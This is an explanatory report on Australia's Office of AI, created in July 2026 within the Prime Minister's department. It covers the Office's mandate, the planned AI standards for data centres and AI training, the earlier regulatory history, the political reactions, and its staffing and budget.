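# Australia's Office of AI: its mandate, its place in government, and its resources and powers

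## How the Australian government handled AI before July 2026

The Office of AI is a unit inside Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese established it on 15 July 2026 to coordinate the federal government's work on artificial intelligence (AI), including the design of a planned set of mandatory rules, the Australian Standards for AI. The government already had a good deal of AI policy by then, and many people were working on it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the industry department) led most of the work. The Attorney-General handled copyright, the Department of Home Affairs led on national security, and regulators applied existing laws. The states largely controlled where anyone could build data centres, the large computing facilities that run AI. What the Office can change depends on what these bodies were already doing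 and which powers they keep.

### Ministers, departments and statutory bodies

Australia has a national government, usually called the federal government or the Commonwealth, along with six states, two self-governing mainland territories and several hundred local councils. At the federal level, ministers exercise most executive power (Australian Constitution Centre, 2023). They are members of Parliament from the governing party or coalition, and they head the public service departments.

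Most of these are line departments, which each run one area of policy, such as education or energy, under their own minister. The Victorian Public Sector Commission describes the same arrangement in its state government and contrasts line departments with central agencies, which have responsibilities across the whole of government. The Department of Finance's *Central departments or central entities* lists three central departments at federal level: Treasury, Finance, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (the Prime Minister's department).

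Parliament creates a statutory body by an Act that sets out its functions and powers, so a minister who wants it to do something outside them generally has to go back to Parliament. Examples include the eSafety Commissioner, who enforces the Online Safety Act 2021, and the regulators of banking and of financial markets, which both already give firms guidance on using AI. The Department of Finance's *Commonwealth Governance Structures Policy (Governance Policy)* separates bodies and structures based on legislation from those that a department sets up administratively within itself. An administrative unit can start work the day it is announced, but no Act sets out its functions and powers.

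### Cabinet and the Prime Minister's department

Ministers settle questions that involve more than one department in Cabinet, the regular meeting of the most senior ministers, chaired by the Prime Minister. Cabinet exists by convention rather than law, but its decisions bind every minister, including those who were absent or disagreed, under the rules in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Cabinet Handbook* (2026). A proposal normally goes to Cabinet if it involves new legislation, affects relations with the states or touches the portfolios of several Cabinet ministers. Most major AI policies meet at least one of these criteria.

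Every proposal to Cabinet needs a sponsoring minister, usually the one whose portfolio covers the subject, and that minister takes full responsibility for it even if officials drafted it. If an Act gives a decision to a particular minister or official, Cabinet may offer its views but cannot make the decision, which limits its role in regulation.

The Prime Minister's department manages the traffic. The consultation rules in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Cabinet Handbook* work roughly like this:

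- At least ten business days before the meeting, the sponsoring minister's department circulates an exposure draft. Other departments send their comments back to the sponsor, who tries to resolve disputes early. These comments do not go to Cabinet.
- Five business days before the meeting, the proposal reaches a stage known as the coordination final. Cabinet Division, which is part of the Prime Minister's department, now controls the document. Each consulted department can add up to half a page of advice, which its own minister does not clear.
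- Three business days before the meeting, ministers receive the final version with those comments included.

This gives the Prime Minister's department real influence over timing and over whose objections ministers see. The department also advises the Prime Minister, who approves the agenda and whose view prevails on the rare occasions when Cabinet cannot reach a collective decision. But the sponsoring minister is responsible for the substance of a proposal, and the department is usually coordinating work that another minister has started.

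The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Corporate Plan 2025–26*, in force before the Office existed, already described the department's job as coordinating and overseeing work across the public service to produce a unified approach. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, also linked AI policy to the Cabinet process, because he was Cabinet Secretary and in charge of Cabinet's day-to-day procedure.

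### The states and National Cabinet

The states control most decisions about planning and water. This matters far more for data centres than for chatbots, because a data centre developer needs a site, a large supply of electricity and often a lot of water for cooling. In *AI in Australia's interests*, the speech announcing the Office, Albanese acknowledged that rules on location, energy and water involve every level of government and "their overlapping powers". The federal government had by then published a non-binding list of expectations for large developers, dated March 2026.

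Federal and state ministers already had forums for discussing these issues. The Australian Government (2026), in its response to a Senate inquiry on AI, reported that the council of energy and climate ministers was working on data centres' effects on the electricity grid, while the council of water ministers was considering their effects on water management. The federal government was also exploring with the states how to coordinate approvals for projects that met agreed principles. This work was probably only exploratory, since a federal minister cannot issue a state planning approval.

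The leaders themselves meet in National Cabinet, which consists of the Prime Minister, the six state premiers and the two territory chief ministers. It began in March 2020 to coordinate the response to COVID-19 and replaced the Council of Australian Governments. The Prime Minister chairs its meetings, which take place at least four times a year, and its members prefer to decide by consensus.

Despite its name, National Cabinet makes political agreements, whereas decisions of the federal Cabinet bind federal ministers. The Parliamentary Education Office's *National Cabinet* explains that the leaders cannot make laws there. Each remains accountable to a separate parliament and has to take any necessary legislation back to it. Under National Cabinet's terms of reference, each government keeps its own powers, and decisions should, where appropriate, leave it free to choose how it reaches the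 agreed outcome. Two premiers can therefore agree to a national approach to data centres and apply it differently. A branch of the Prime Minister's department is the secretariat for these meetings, so the department was coordinating between governments as well as within the federal one.

### From mandatory guardrails to existing laws

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had been consulting on AI regulation since 2023, and for a while it was moving towards new legislation. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, its September 2024 proposals paper, set out ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. These would have applied to developers and deployers of AI systems, and they centred on testing, transparency and accountability. They were meant to impose duties before harm occurred, rather than rely on complaints under consumer or privacy law afterwards. The department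 also sought views on how to cover general-purpose models, which have no single intended use by which to judge their risk.

It offered three ways to give the guardrails legal force:

- **Domain by domain:** amend existing regulatory frameworks so that each includes the guardrails.
- **Framework legislation:** pass one framework law and amend existing Acts to fit it.
- **Whole of economy:** pass a new AI Act that applies across every sector.

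Amending existing frameworks would have left each regulator to apply the guardrails in its own field, while an AI Act would have set common rules for all of them.

The department wrote that consultations had shown the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Unlike gene technology and nuclear technology, AI had few Australian rules aimed at its development, and most people who made submissions to the earlier consultation thought voluntary ethics principles were no longer enough in high-risk settings. The new consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024, and by 17 October the government had published 275 submissions (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024, *Taking responsibility*). The Department of Home Affairs made its *Home Affairs submission* partly to contribute to the guardrails and partly to highlight its own efforts on AI.

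The government changed course on 2 December 2025, when it released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), which covers investment, skills, public services and safety. Under the plan, the government would build on existing laws, most of them technology-neutral, and make targeted changes where it found gaps. Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025) described this as a retreat from earlier plans for high-risk uses, and the law firm Mallesons, in *Australia's AI Plan*, called it a "light touch" approach that left out the mandatory guardrails. The plan called existing legal frameworks "robust", though the industry department had called the regulatory system unfit for AI's distinct risks fifteen months earlier.

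The plan also confirmed that agencies and regulators would remain responsible for identifying, assessing and addressing AI harms in their own fields. A new AI Safety Institute would give them technical advice but would not be a regulator. Defence, intelligence and law enforcement agencies had separate arrangements for their own AI work.

Lawyers and other specialists disagreed about whether this was wise. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported both views. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the approach, arguing that AI's uses are so varied that it makes more sense to look for specific gaps in the law than to legislate for all of AI at once. A critic in the same article compared the plan to regulating drones with road rules, saying that older laws mostly don't cover the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only producing text.

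Another objection concerned coordination more than coverage. Rosie Evans, a senior investigator at the competition regulator, wrote in March 2025 that without an enforceable regime specifically for AI, Australia might struggle to achieve the regulatory cohesion its government wanted. The IAPP repeated her warning in *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* when the plan came out. She was writing about earlier policy documents, but her point also applies to the plan. Even if existing laws together cover most harms, they may still leave a company or citizen dealing with several regulators who interpret the same AI system differently.

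### Twenty-one agencies and one response

By mid-2026, federal work on AI looked roughly as follows, according to the National AI Plan, the response to the Senate inquiry and Albanese's July speech.

| Minister or portfolio | AI work |
|---|---|
| Industry and Innovation | The National AI Plan and general AI policy |
| Attorney-General | Copyright, privacy law, and a legal framework for automated decisions in government services |
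| Treasury | AI and productivity; a review of how consumer law applies to AI |
| Employment and Workplace Relations | Talks with employers, workers and unions about AI at work |
| Education | AI in schools, with state and territory ministers |
| Communications | A planned digital duty of care for technology companies |
| Climate Change and Energy | Energy questions, with the states and energy market bodies |
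| Health | Reviews of AI in health care and in medical device software |
| Defence and Home Affairs | AI in defence and national security |

The government's response to the Senate inquiry illustrates how this worked in practice. The Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024, and the committee delivered its final report, with thirteen recommendations, that November. The government tabled its response, about sixteen pages long, on 1 April 2026, some sixteen months later. The industry department coordinated the response and, according to the document, consulted twenty-one other agencies. Thirteen were departments, and the rest included the Australian Federal Police, the Australian Electoral Commission, the eSafety Commissioner and Safe Work Australia.

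The list is long because the subjects were too varied for any single line department to write about them all with authority. One part deals with copyright, where the government had already ruled out an exception for text and data mining. Another covers the framework for automated decisions, which grew out of the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. Other parts cover jobs and elections.

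Wide consultation is not a fault in itself, and the number of agencies alone does not explain the delay. Responses to parliamentary committees normally go to Cabinet, which requires consultation anyway, and a federal election fell during those sixteen months. It is more telling that the industry department, a line department, coordinated the response, while the Prime Minister's department, a central one, was among the agencies it consulted.

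The public service's own use of AI is separate from the Office's work and is mainly the responsibility of the finance portfolio. The Department of Finance's *A new leadership role for a new era of public service* sets out the role of chief AI officers, senior leaders who promote the use of AI inside their agencies with support from a team in that department. Information Age (2026) reported that 104 of the 106 agencies required to name a chief AI officer had done so by 1 July 2026.

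Outside the public service, people were losing patience with the wider arrangement. Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, described state governments competing for investment and a technology sector complaining that policy lacked coherence. Some members of the governing Labor Party wanted minimal regulation, and even legal exemptions, to attract the companies building the most capable models, while others were far more wary of the technology. At the University of Sydney on 15 July, Albanese said AI affected the work of every minister and department, so it was natural that the response up to then had been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector".

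## What Albanese announced on 15 July 2026 and what the Office was told to do

Albanese proposed to replace this sector-by-sector response with a common set of rules and a unit to coordinate the work on them. The rules, the Australian Standards for AI (the AI standards), would make the March data centre expectations mandatory, in what he called "one regulatory framework". He planned to ask the premiers and chief ministers to agree to this approach at National Cabinet in August and hoped to bring a bill to Parliament early in 2027. The coordinating unit, the Office of AI, started on the day of the announcement.

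Much of the speech was about Australia's bargaining power with AI companies. Albanese argued that Australia can set the terms on which they operate because they need land and energy, and it has plenty of both. He said it has to set those terms before the companies build, because it cannot reopen negotiations afterwards. He drew this lesson from social media, where he thought the world should have acted a decade ago. He also wanted companies to develop AI in Australia instead of using the country as "a data warehouse for AI products made overseas". That would include training, the computation in which a model learns from large amounts of data. But he said the government would not try to legislate for every possible risk, since Australia could then lose the investment altogether.

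Albanese cited civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s as precedents for coordination. The genetics work led to the Gene Technology Act 2000 and a statutory regulator who licenses dealings with genetically modified organisms. Albanese announced a coordinating unit and did not mention a regulator. Even so, Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes the speech as a significant shift in policy.

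### Three official descriptions of the Office's job

The government described the Office in the speech, in a media release Albanese issued the same day with Industry Minister Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton, and on the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* web page. The wording differs noticeably between them.

| Description | Tasks included | Tasks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Coordinate the design of the AI standards; bring together ministers' work on AI | Passing the standards into law and putting them into effect; attracting AI training |
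| Media release | "Accelerate implementation" of the standards "on a national level" | Designing the standards; bringing together ministers' other work |
| Department's web page | Coordinate across federal agencies to "design and legislate" the standards and "unlock AI training in Australia"; bring together ministers' work | Putting the standards into effect once they are law; working with the states |

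The speech covers the widest range of subjects, because ministers' AI work runs from schools to defence. It is vaguer about what the Office does with that work. Coordinating the design of a set of rules could mean writing them or chairing meetings while the industry department writes them. Albanese said the Office would work closely with Ayres and Charlton, but he did not say who would write the rules.

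In the release, the three ministers wrote about implementing standards that did not yet exist. They probably meant turning the standards into law and applying them across the country, since they also wrote that "implementation" would deliver a framework for large data centres and AI training. They did not mention the Office's role in bringing together other ministers' work, so anyone who read only the release could reasonably have taken the Office for a data centre unit.

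The department's wording is the fullest. Only Parliament can legislate, so for officials "legislate" has to mean preparing a bill, which involves settling the policy, taking it through Cabinet and instructing the bill's drafters. This is a more definite job than coordinating a design, and it makes the Office easier to judge because anyone can check whether a bill has reached Parliament.

"Unlock AI training" is a different kind of task because it sets an economic goal. Albanese said in the speech that he wanted more companies to develop AI in Australia, but he did not assign this to the Office. Unlocking implies removing obstacles, and the obstacle companies had complained about most publicly was uncertainty over copyright. In the next sentence, the department promised strong copyright protections for Australian creators. The Office therefore has to help bring in AI training while protecting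 the people whose work developers may want to train on, and the department does not say on the page which aim should prevail if they conflict.

On the afternoon of the speech, Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation, added in *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing* that the Office would bring issues together with the states and territories as well as across the federal government. This role fits the planned rules better than the web page's description does, because the states control planning. He also mistakenly placed the Office in "the Prime Minister's office". It is in the department, which is staffed by public servants, not in the Prime Minister's private office.

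### How wide the standards would be

Some of the confusion about the Office came from confusion about the AI standards. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call from inside Labor* (2026), published on the morning of the speech, listed energy, copyright, productivity, education and labour rights among the issues the standards would cover. After the speech, Karvelas asked Ayres several times whether the legislation would go beyond data centres. Ayres repeatedly referred to large data centres and the training of AI inside them. He said workplaces, skills and education would stay with the ministers already responsible for them.

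The next morning, Melissa Clarke of the ABC again asked whether the government would extend the standards to AI's effects on users, the ethics of its use, workplaces and education. Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation, replied that under the National AI Plan ministers handled such questions in their own areas, and that the AI Safety Institute would deal with safety and ethics (*Interview on ABC AM with Melissa Clarke*).

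Albanese was less careful in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Radio interview* with ABC Sydney, where he spoke of legislation on "the full suite of issues" that AI raised for Australia and the world. But his examples were mostly data centres and artists' work, close to what Ayres had described. The July plan is easiest to understand as a fairly narrow law combined with a broad instruction to coordinate.

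Albanese later announced that the bill would also contain mandatory AI protections and create a regulator to enforce them, according to *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation* by the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the national union body. Neither the protections nor the regulator was in the July speech or release.

### Which work stayed with ministers

Albanese listed each minister's AI work and left all of it with them. The table shows what he listed for each minister and which part of the planned standards it relates to.

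| Minister | Work described in the speech | Overlap with the planned standards |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and Innovation, with the assistant minister | Working closely with the Office | The whole set |
| Climate Change and Energy | Work with state and territory ministers and energy market bodies | Power supply and the cost of grid connections |
| Attorney-General | Consultation on copyright and protections for artists | Artists' control of work used in AI training |
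| Treasurer | AI's part in the productivity agenda | None stated |
| Employment | Talks with employers, workers and unions about AI at work | None stated |
| Education | Talks with state and territory ministers about AI in schools | None stated |
| Communications | Design of a digital duty of care | None stated |
| Deputy Prime Minister (defence) and Home Affairs | National security work with their agencies and the Five Eyes intelligence partners | A general aim of protecting national security |

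The Office has a clear product in the first three rows, because the results of that work have to fit into one bill. Ministers still lead that work. Ayres told Karvelas that Attorney-General Michelle Rowland would "continue to lead" the copyright work "under the framework". In the other rows, the Office's only stated task is to bring the work together, which could mean anything from keeping a list of projects to resolving disputes between departments.

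Albanese's list left out the health reviews and the finance portfolio's work on AI in the public service, both of which were already under way. He mentioned the risks that chatbots pose to children but didn't name a minister responsible for them.

### Employment and education

In the week before the speech, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published an analysis of AI's effects on the labour market, which Albanese called the first research of its kind by any government. He said that graduate employment was high and that software and technology jobs were growing. Amanda Rishworth, the Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations, was slightly less positive in *Interview with Sally Sara*. She said the research had found some softening in the sectors most exposed to AI, although jobs there were still growing. She promised a framework for monitoring job losses and acknowledged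 that she could not predict the future. The healthy labour market in mid-2026 is reassuring about the effects of the first few years of chatbots, but is weak evidence about what more capable systems will do.

Rishworth was also talking to unions and employers about how businesses should introduce AI. In the Minister for Industry and Innovation's *Interview on Sky AM Agenda with Laura Jayes*, Ayres described this as work with a tripartite group of government, business and unions. Some unions wanted the power to block AI in workplaces where it would affect jobs. Braddish and Maher (2026) reported in *News and politics* that Rishworth had ruled out a union veto by the day of the speech.

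A second process began at the Labor Party's national conference, held in Adelaide from 23 to 25 July. The conference sets the party's platform, which guides a Labor government but is not law. The draft platform already called for employers to consult workers "meaningfully" if AI would affect their jobs. Gadens' *ALP National Conference endorses Fair AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that party negotiators agreed on 22 July to add a Fair AI Taskforce of unions, ordinary party members and AI experts, and that delegates approved it unanimously the next day.

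It is not entirely clear what sort of body the taskforce would be. Brown reported in *'That's not true'* that delegates had backed plans for the government to set it up. Rishworth, the Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations, described it as a way to have a conversation within the Labor Party, the community and the workforce. When Karvelas asked whether it might lead to changes in industrial relations law, Rishworth said no.

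None of these accounts gives the Office a role in the employment work. Rishworth did not mention the Office to Sara, even though their interview began with AI and took place within about a week of the announcement. Gadens, a law firm, treats the taskforce and the AI standards as separate tracks, but says the taskforce's recommendations could influence the drafting of the standards. If they do, the Office would be an obvious body to bring the two together, though this is an inference from its general mandate.

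There is even less on record about education. Albanese said the Education Minister was meeting his state and territory counterparts that day to discuss AI in schools. The states run public schools, so here too a federal minister has to negotiate. Albanese did not announce a result or give the Office any part in the talks, and Ayres's statement that education stayed with the responsible ministers also suggests the Office had no part in them.

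### Why the announcement came in July

Middleton attributes the timing to the state rivalry, industry complaints and Labor divisions, and writes that Albanese "moved to take control of debate" just before the conference. Her account is persuasive, but some parts of it are better supported than others.

Albanese warned that if Australia's governments and companies each dealt with the world separately, as a "disparate collection", others would write the rules. Governments had investment to compete for. Hamish MacDonald, who interviewed Albanese on ABC Sydney, said about 44 data centre projects were seeking power in New South Wales, with a combined demand of 11 gigawatts. Ayres said local councils in the Upper Hunter, a coal region in the same state, were keen to attract large data centres. But Karvelas told Ayres that Queensland's government was reluctant to sign up because it feared higher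 electricity prices. National rules would therefore have to restrain governments that were competing for projects while reassuring those that were wary of them.

Business groups welcomed the Office for a simpler reason, which was coordination. Andrew McKellar, who heads the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, the country's largest business chamber, singled out the idea of "a central coordination point within government" in *Andrew McKellar interview on Sky News about response to government announcement on AI* (2026). A company planning a large data centre may have to deal with federal ministers for industry, energy and copyright as well as a state planning authority.

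Coherence alone would not resolve some companies' concerns. Anthropic, the American maker of the chatbot Claude, had signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in April. It had since reportedly warned that its planned investments depended on clarity about copyright, according to Computer Weekly's *Australia launches Office of AI to drive world-first national framework* (2026). The Office could make it easier to find out who was handling the copyright question, but ministers would still have to settle it.

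The pressure inside Labor is the best documented. De Silva's *Labor national conference will discuss AI at annual three-day event in Adelaide* reported that unions were seeking assurances before the conference about AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Rintoul's *Anthony Albanese's artificial intelligence pivot to aggressive government regulation opens way for AI fight* mentions that the party's review of the 2025 election had warned about AI and online disinformation in future campaigns. It also mentions that after the May 2026 budget, opponents of the government's changes to capital gains tax mocked them with AI-generated memes and deepfakes. It describes the speech as a pivot away from waiting for technology companies to regulate themselves.

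Clarke asked Ayres whether pressure from party members had contributed to the move to mandatory rules. Ayres said the government listened to everyone, including Labor's members of Parliament, but called the decision "an evolution" of its existing approach. The content of the data centre rules did evolve from the March expectations, which large technology companies had already accepted in memoranda of understanding. But Karvelas, who had pressed Ayres about legislation before, told him the government had not seemed keen on it. Albanese had also rejected an economy-wide AI Act. Making the expectations compulsory eight days before a conference where AI was bound to come up looks at least partly political.

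The Opposition and the Greens criticised the plan for opposite reasons. Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the Office "more bureaucracy" and later dismissed the speech as "motherhood statements". His deputy, Jane Hume, warned that overregulation would leave Australia behind. The Greens thought the plan was too friendly to industry. Senator David Shoebridge said Labor was treating slow approvals as the problem when people were worried about having no say, and his party wanted a moratorium on new data centres until the standards existed. Ayres called that "a pretty dopey position". Taylor's complaint about missing detail had some merit, though the release did list several specific duties for data centres, including a legal obligation to underwrite new power supply.

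### The "doomed to failure" objection

Ed Husic, the Labor MP who used this phrase, was industry minister when the industry department proposed mandatory guardrails in 2024, and lost the portfolio after the 2025 election. He was speaking on Sky News on 14 July, the day before Albanese's speech. FBC News' *'Getting this right'* (2026), a report from the Australian news agency AAP, carried his comments.

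Husic's target was more specific than some headlines suggested. He said that giving large technology companies a social licence, meaning public acceptance of what they do, was a path "sadly doomed to failure". He said governments had tried self-regulation for a couple of decades without success, and "it won't work on a financial basis for these firms". No company, he argued, would introduce guardrails against the risks on its own. This is the logic of a collective action problem. Safeguards cost money, and a company that pays for them while its rivals do not is at a disadvantage, so each waits for the others unless the law binds them all.

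This is a strong argument against voluntary commitments such as the data centre expectations and memoranda of understanding. It is much weaker against rules that Albanese had promised to make "clear, consistent and mandatory". Charlton came close to conceding Husic's point that companies will not restrain themselves without enforcement when he described the aim in the media release as a "clear and enforceable social licence".

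Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation, was less forthcoming when Karvelas reminded him that the government had rebuffed Husic's guardrails and asked whether Husic had been right. He answered that Albanese had announced standards for large data centres, then listed the government's progress since mid-2025, including the National AI Plan and the AI Safety Institute. He did not say whether Husic was right, or address the part of the objection that still applies after the move to mandatory rules. The 2024 guardrails would have required developers and deployers to test high-risk AI systems and be open about them. A law on the power, water and location of data centres does not require this, however strictly regulators enforce it.

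Husic softened his criticism on 16 July, telling the ABC that the announcement was "the start of a shift" and praising the involvement of the states and territories. He said he expected more detail to follow. His original comments are better read as a case for binding rules than as opposition to the Office, which he did not single out in the remarks AAP reported.

### The "first country" claim

Albanese said Australia would be the first country to put these issues into "a single, national framework". He had just been talking about where data centres go and how much power and water they use, and before that about artists' control of their work. In the release, the ministers said the framework "for large data centres and AI training" would be the first that any government had legislated. Both claims are about combining particular subjects, so they don't mean that no other country has a law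 on AI.

Some of the coverage made that larger claim. Braddish and Maher wrote that Australia would be first to consolidate AI regulation into "a single comprehensive structure", which is wrong if it means a general law on AI. In Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026), Vitomir Kovanović, a professor at Adelaide University, welcomed the Office but said the announcement was about three years late, and pointed to the European Union's AI Act.

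The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its duties phased in afterwards. It bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, publish a summary of their training content, and document the energy their models consume. The Act therefore already covers part of what the Australian ministers called AI training. It does not regulate where developers can build data centres or make them pay for new power stations or water infrastructure. The word "country" can be defended because the EU is a union of countries, but that defence is rather technical, since EU regulations apply directly in all of them.

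South Korea is a more awkward comparison because it is a single country. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, six months before the speech, regulates "high-impact" AI, requires companies to tell users about generative AI, and provides for government support for AI data centres and training data. One national law therefore already covered both AI rules and data centres. But its data centre provisions mainly promote them, while Albanese proposed making developers meet conditions on energy and water.

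On a fair reading, Australia could be the first country to combine binding rules on the location, power and water use of large data centres with protections for work used in AI training in one national framework. It would not be the first to have a national AI law, and it was behind both the EU and South Korea on the safety of AI systems. Their laws were in force on 15 July 2026, but Australia had no bill before Parliament and no agreement with the states, so even the narrower claim about a combined framework was a prediction.

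## The Office's place in the department, its staff and its budget

The unit coordinating work on that bill started with two named senior officials. The Prime Minister's department (PM&C) did not include an Office of AI in its organisation chart of 30 June 2026. Its chart of 23 July, published eight days after Albanese's speech, lists Fergus Hanson as Head of Office and Peter Good as an assistant secretary under him. The charts of 27 July and 3 August list the same two officials. No later chart was found, so this information covers only the Office's first three weeks, and it may well have grown since.

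### Ranks and reporting lines

The Secretary, a public servant and not a politician, runs the department. Deputy secretaries run its groups, first assistant secretaries run the divisions within a group, and assistant secretaries run the branches within a division. The charts leave out the directors and policy officers below that level, who do most of the daily work.

The Secretary is Steven Kennedy, who previously ran the Treasury. Middleton reports that in August 2025 Kennedy told a productivity roundtable that the government had tried to stop public servants using personal AI accounts for work, but had failed because so many were already doing it.

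On all three charts since the announcement, the Office appears between two divisions of the Governance and Corporate Group. One division runs the department's technology and security, and the other looks after its people and finances. The Office therefore most likely belongs to this group, which would make the reporting line as follows:

- Good reports to Hanson.
- Hanson reports to Cameron Gifford, the deputy secretary in charge of the group.
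- Gifford reports to Kennedy, who answers to the Prime Minister.

Neither the charts nor the Office's web page describes this reporting chain explicitly, so Hanson may report to Kennedy more directly than the order of the entries suggests. The charts list two other special units, the Office for Women and the Fuel Supply Taskforce, straight after the Secretary and his chief of staff, ahead of all the groups. Their heads probably report to Kennedy without a deputy secretary in between.

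The reporting line changed briefly in late July. The chart of 27 July lists Gifford as Secretary and places Andrew Walter, who heads the Government division, beside him at the top of the group. Kennedy was back on the chart a week later, so Gifford was probably standing in for him. The Office's entry stayed the same.

The Governance and Corporate Group is a slightly odd place for a policy unit. Apart from the Office, it mostly runs the department, handles legal policy and manages the government's business with Parliament. The department does not explain the choice on the Office's web page. Legal policy officials in the same group could help with a bill, and being outside the economic group may make the Office look more neutral to departments that worry about industry's influence.

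But the placement also means the Office has to coordinate with colleagues within its own department. On the 3 August chart, the branches for industry, science and digital policy and for climate change and energy are in the Economy, Industry and Resources Group. The branch for relations with the states is in the Social Policy and Cabinet Group, along with Cabinet Division, which controls the last stages of any proposal to Cabinet. Domestic security is in a third group. Judging by these titles, the Office's work involves four of the department's five groups before it reaches any other department.

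### Fergus Hanson and Peter Good

Hanson's rank is not clear from the title "Head of Office". An assistant secretary normally reports to a first assistant secretary, so Hanson is probably a first assistant secretary or higher. The department has given similar titles to quite senior people. PM&C's chart of 12 August 2025 lists Tony Sheehan as head of a taskforce carrying out the recommendations of a royal commission on suicide among veterans and defence personnel, with a first assistant secretary as his deputy.

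Fergus Hanson's entry in the Australian Government's official directory gives his address as One National Circuit in Canberra, the department's headquarters, but includes no biography. Several think tanks have published profiles of a Fergus Hanson who specialises in cyber and foreign policy. He is almost certainly the same person, though neither the charts nor the directory confirms this.

This Hanson started out as a diplomat in the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, where he worked from 2004 to 2007, according to the Lowy Institute's *Fergus Hanson*. For the last two of those years he was at the embassy in The Hague, where he handled Australia's relations with five international legal organisations. He then joined the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney, and produced its opinion poll from 2008.

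His work then moved towards technology. He went to Georgetown University in Washington on a 2011 Fulbright scholarship to study how the US government was adopting new technologies. According to Brookings' *Fergus Hanson*, he was a visiting fellow at that Washington think tank in 2012 and researched "ediplomacy", the use of digital tools by foreign ministries. He later became director of the International Cyber Policy Centre at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence and security think tank in Canberra. According to the biographical note by Theodorakis in *The Convergence Puzzle*, a collection on cybersecurity, he also wrote the book *Internet Wars* and, while working for the philanthropist Andrew Forrest, led the creation of the Freedom Fund, an anti-slavery charity in London.

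Hanson's profiles end with the Strategic Policy Institute, which leaves a gap in the record before he joined the Office. No announcement of his appointment has been found, so the length of his term, his pay and how the department recruited him are unclear. The 3 August chart marks Kennedy's post as a statutory appointment but not Hanson's, as one would expect, since no Act created the Office.

Hanson's experience is strongest in security, foreign governments and technology policy. He has little recorded experience in electricity, planning or copyright, the main subjects of the planned bill. Good has more experience in domestic policy. By August 2025 he was running the department's branch for industry, innovation, science and communications, and the last chart before the announcement shows him responsible for industry, science and digital policy. His branch probably followed the industry department's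 AI work on the Prime Minister's behalf, so he would have known the National AI Plan and the officials who wrote it.

Cate Setterfield took over Good's old branch, which kept its name and its place in the economic group rather than becoming the Office. The department now has two teams that could claim responsibility for technology policy, and it has not publicly explained how they divide the work.

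Good's new post has no branch title on any of the three charts, although almost every other assistant secretary has one. The Office may have been too new to have a settled structure, or it may not have needed a title for its only branch.

### Compared with two other units

The Office for Women advises on gender equality. The Fuel Supply Taskforce has teams for energy policy and for data and reporting. The table shows the number of senior posts each unit had on the 2026 charts.

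| Chart | Office of AI | Office for Women | Fuel Supply Taskforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Not listed | 5 | 6 |
| 23 July | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 27 July | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 August | 2 | 5 | 4 |

By this measure, the Office of AI is less than half the size of the Office for Women, which has an executive director, a first assistant secretary and three assistant secretaries. The assistant secretaries cover economic policy, gender-based violence and social policy, and gender equality systems. The Office for Women had the same five posts in August 2025, so it looks like a settled part of the department.

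The taskforce was not on PM&C's chart of 7 October 2025, but had seven senior posts on the chart of 14 April 2026. It then lost its teams for stakeholder management, implementation and legal policy one after another. The department staffed the taskforce at least partly by moving its own people. Janet Quigley, the taskforce's first assistant secretary, was running the resilience and crisis management division in August 2025. Alex Stevenson led the taskforce's stakeholder team in April and was running the Pacific branch by the end of June.

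Either unit could be a model for the Office of AI. If the Office's main job is to get a bill through Parliament, the department could wind it down afterwards, much as it has been shrinking the taskforce. Coordinating ministers' work on AI has no obvious end date and would suit a permanent unit like the Office for Women. Albanese did not set an end date for the Office, which is slight evidence that it will be permanent, but a later prime minister could close it without Parliament's approval.

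The number of senior posts is a crude measure of a unit's size, because one assistant secretary may have a handful of staff and another several dozen, and the charts do not show how many each has. The comparison does show how many senior people can represent each unit in meetings with other departments. The Office had two, and this number matters a good deal for a coordinating body.

### Staff numbers and money

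No figure for the Office's total staff or budget appears to be public. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet gives neither on the Office's web page and does not name Hanson there. There also appears to be no public information about job advertisements or secondments, in which another department lends the Office an employee. Secondments would matter because the industry department has most of the government's experience in AI policy and might keep paying the staff it lent.

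A department can absorb the cost of a new unit by moving staff and money from other work within its existing budget. This need not raise total spending, but the staff who move stop doing their previous work. Alternatively, the government can give the department new money, which normally appears in the budget papers as a separate measure with a figure for each year.

The limited evidence suggests that the department absorbed at least some of the cost at first, since Good was already on its payroll. Hanson was not on the 30 June chart and looks like an outside recruit, so his salary was probably an addition. Setterfield was not on that chart either, and filling Good's old post may also have added to the cost.

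Even with the Office's two new senior posts, the department had two fewer senior posts on 3 August than on 30 June, because four at assistant secretary level disappeared from the charts. Two of those were in the Fuel Supply Taskforce. The department also folded aged care into the health branch and put the Office of Impact Analysis and the behavioural economics team, previously separate, under one assistant secretary. It did not necessarily make these cuts to pay for the Office, since the taskforce had been shrinking since April. The charts do not show whether the number of junior staff changed.

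The Office is unlikely to be named in the May 2026 budget, which came two months before the announcement. Budget papers include a general allowance for decisions the government has made but not announced, and this could in theory have included money for the Office. The sources below are more likely to have information about it.

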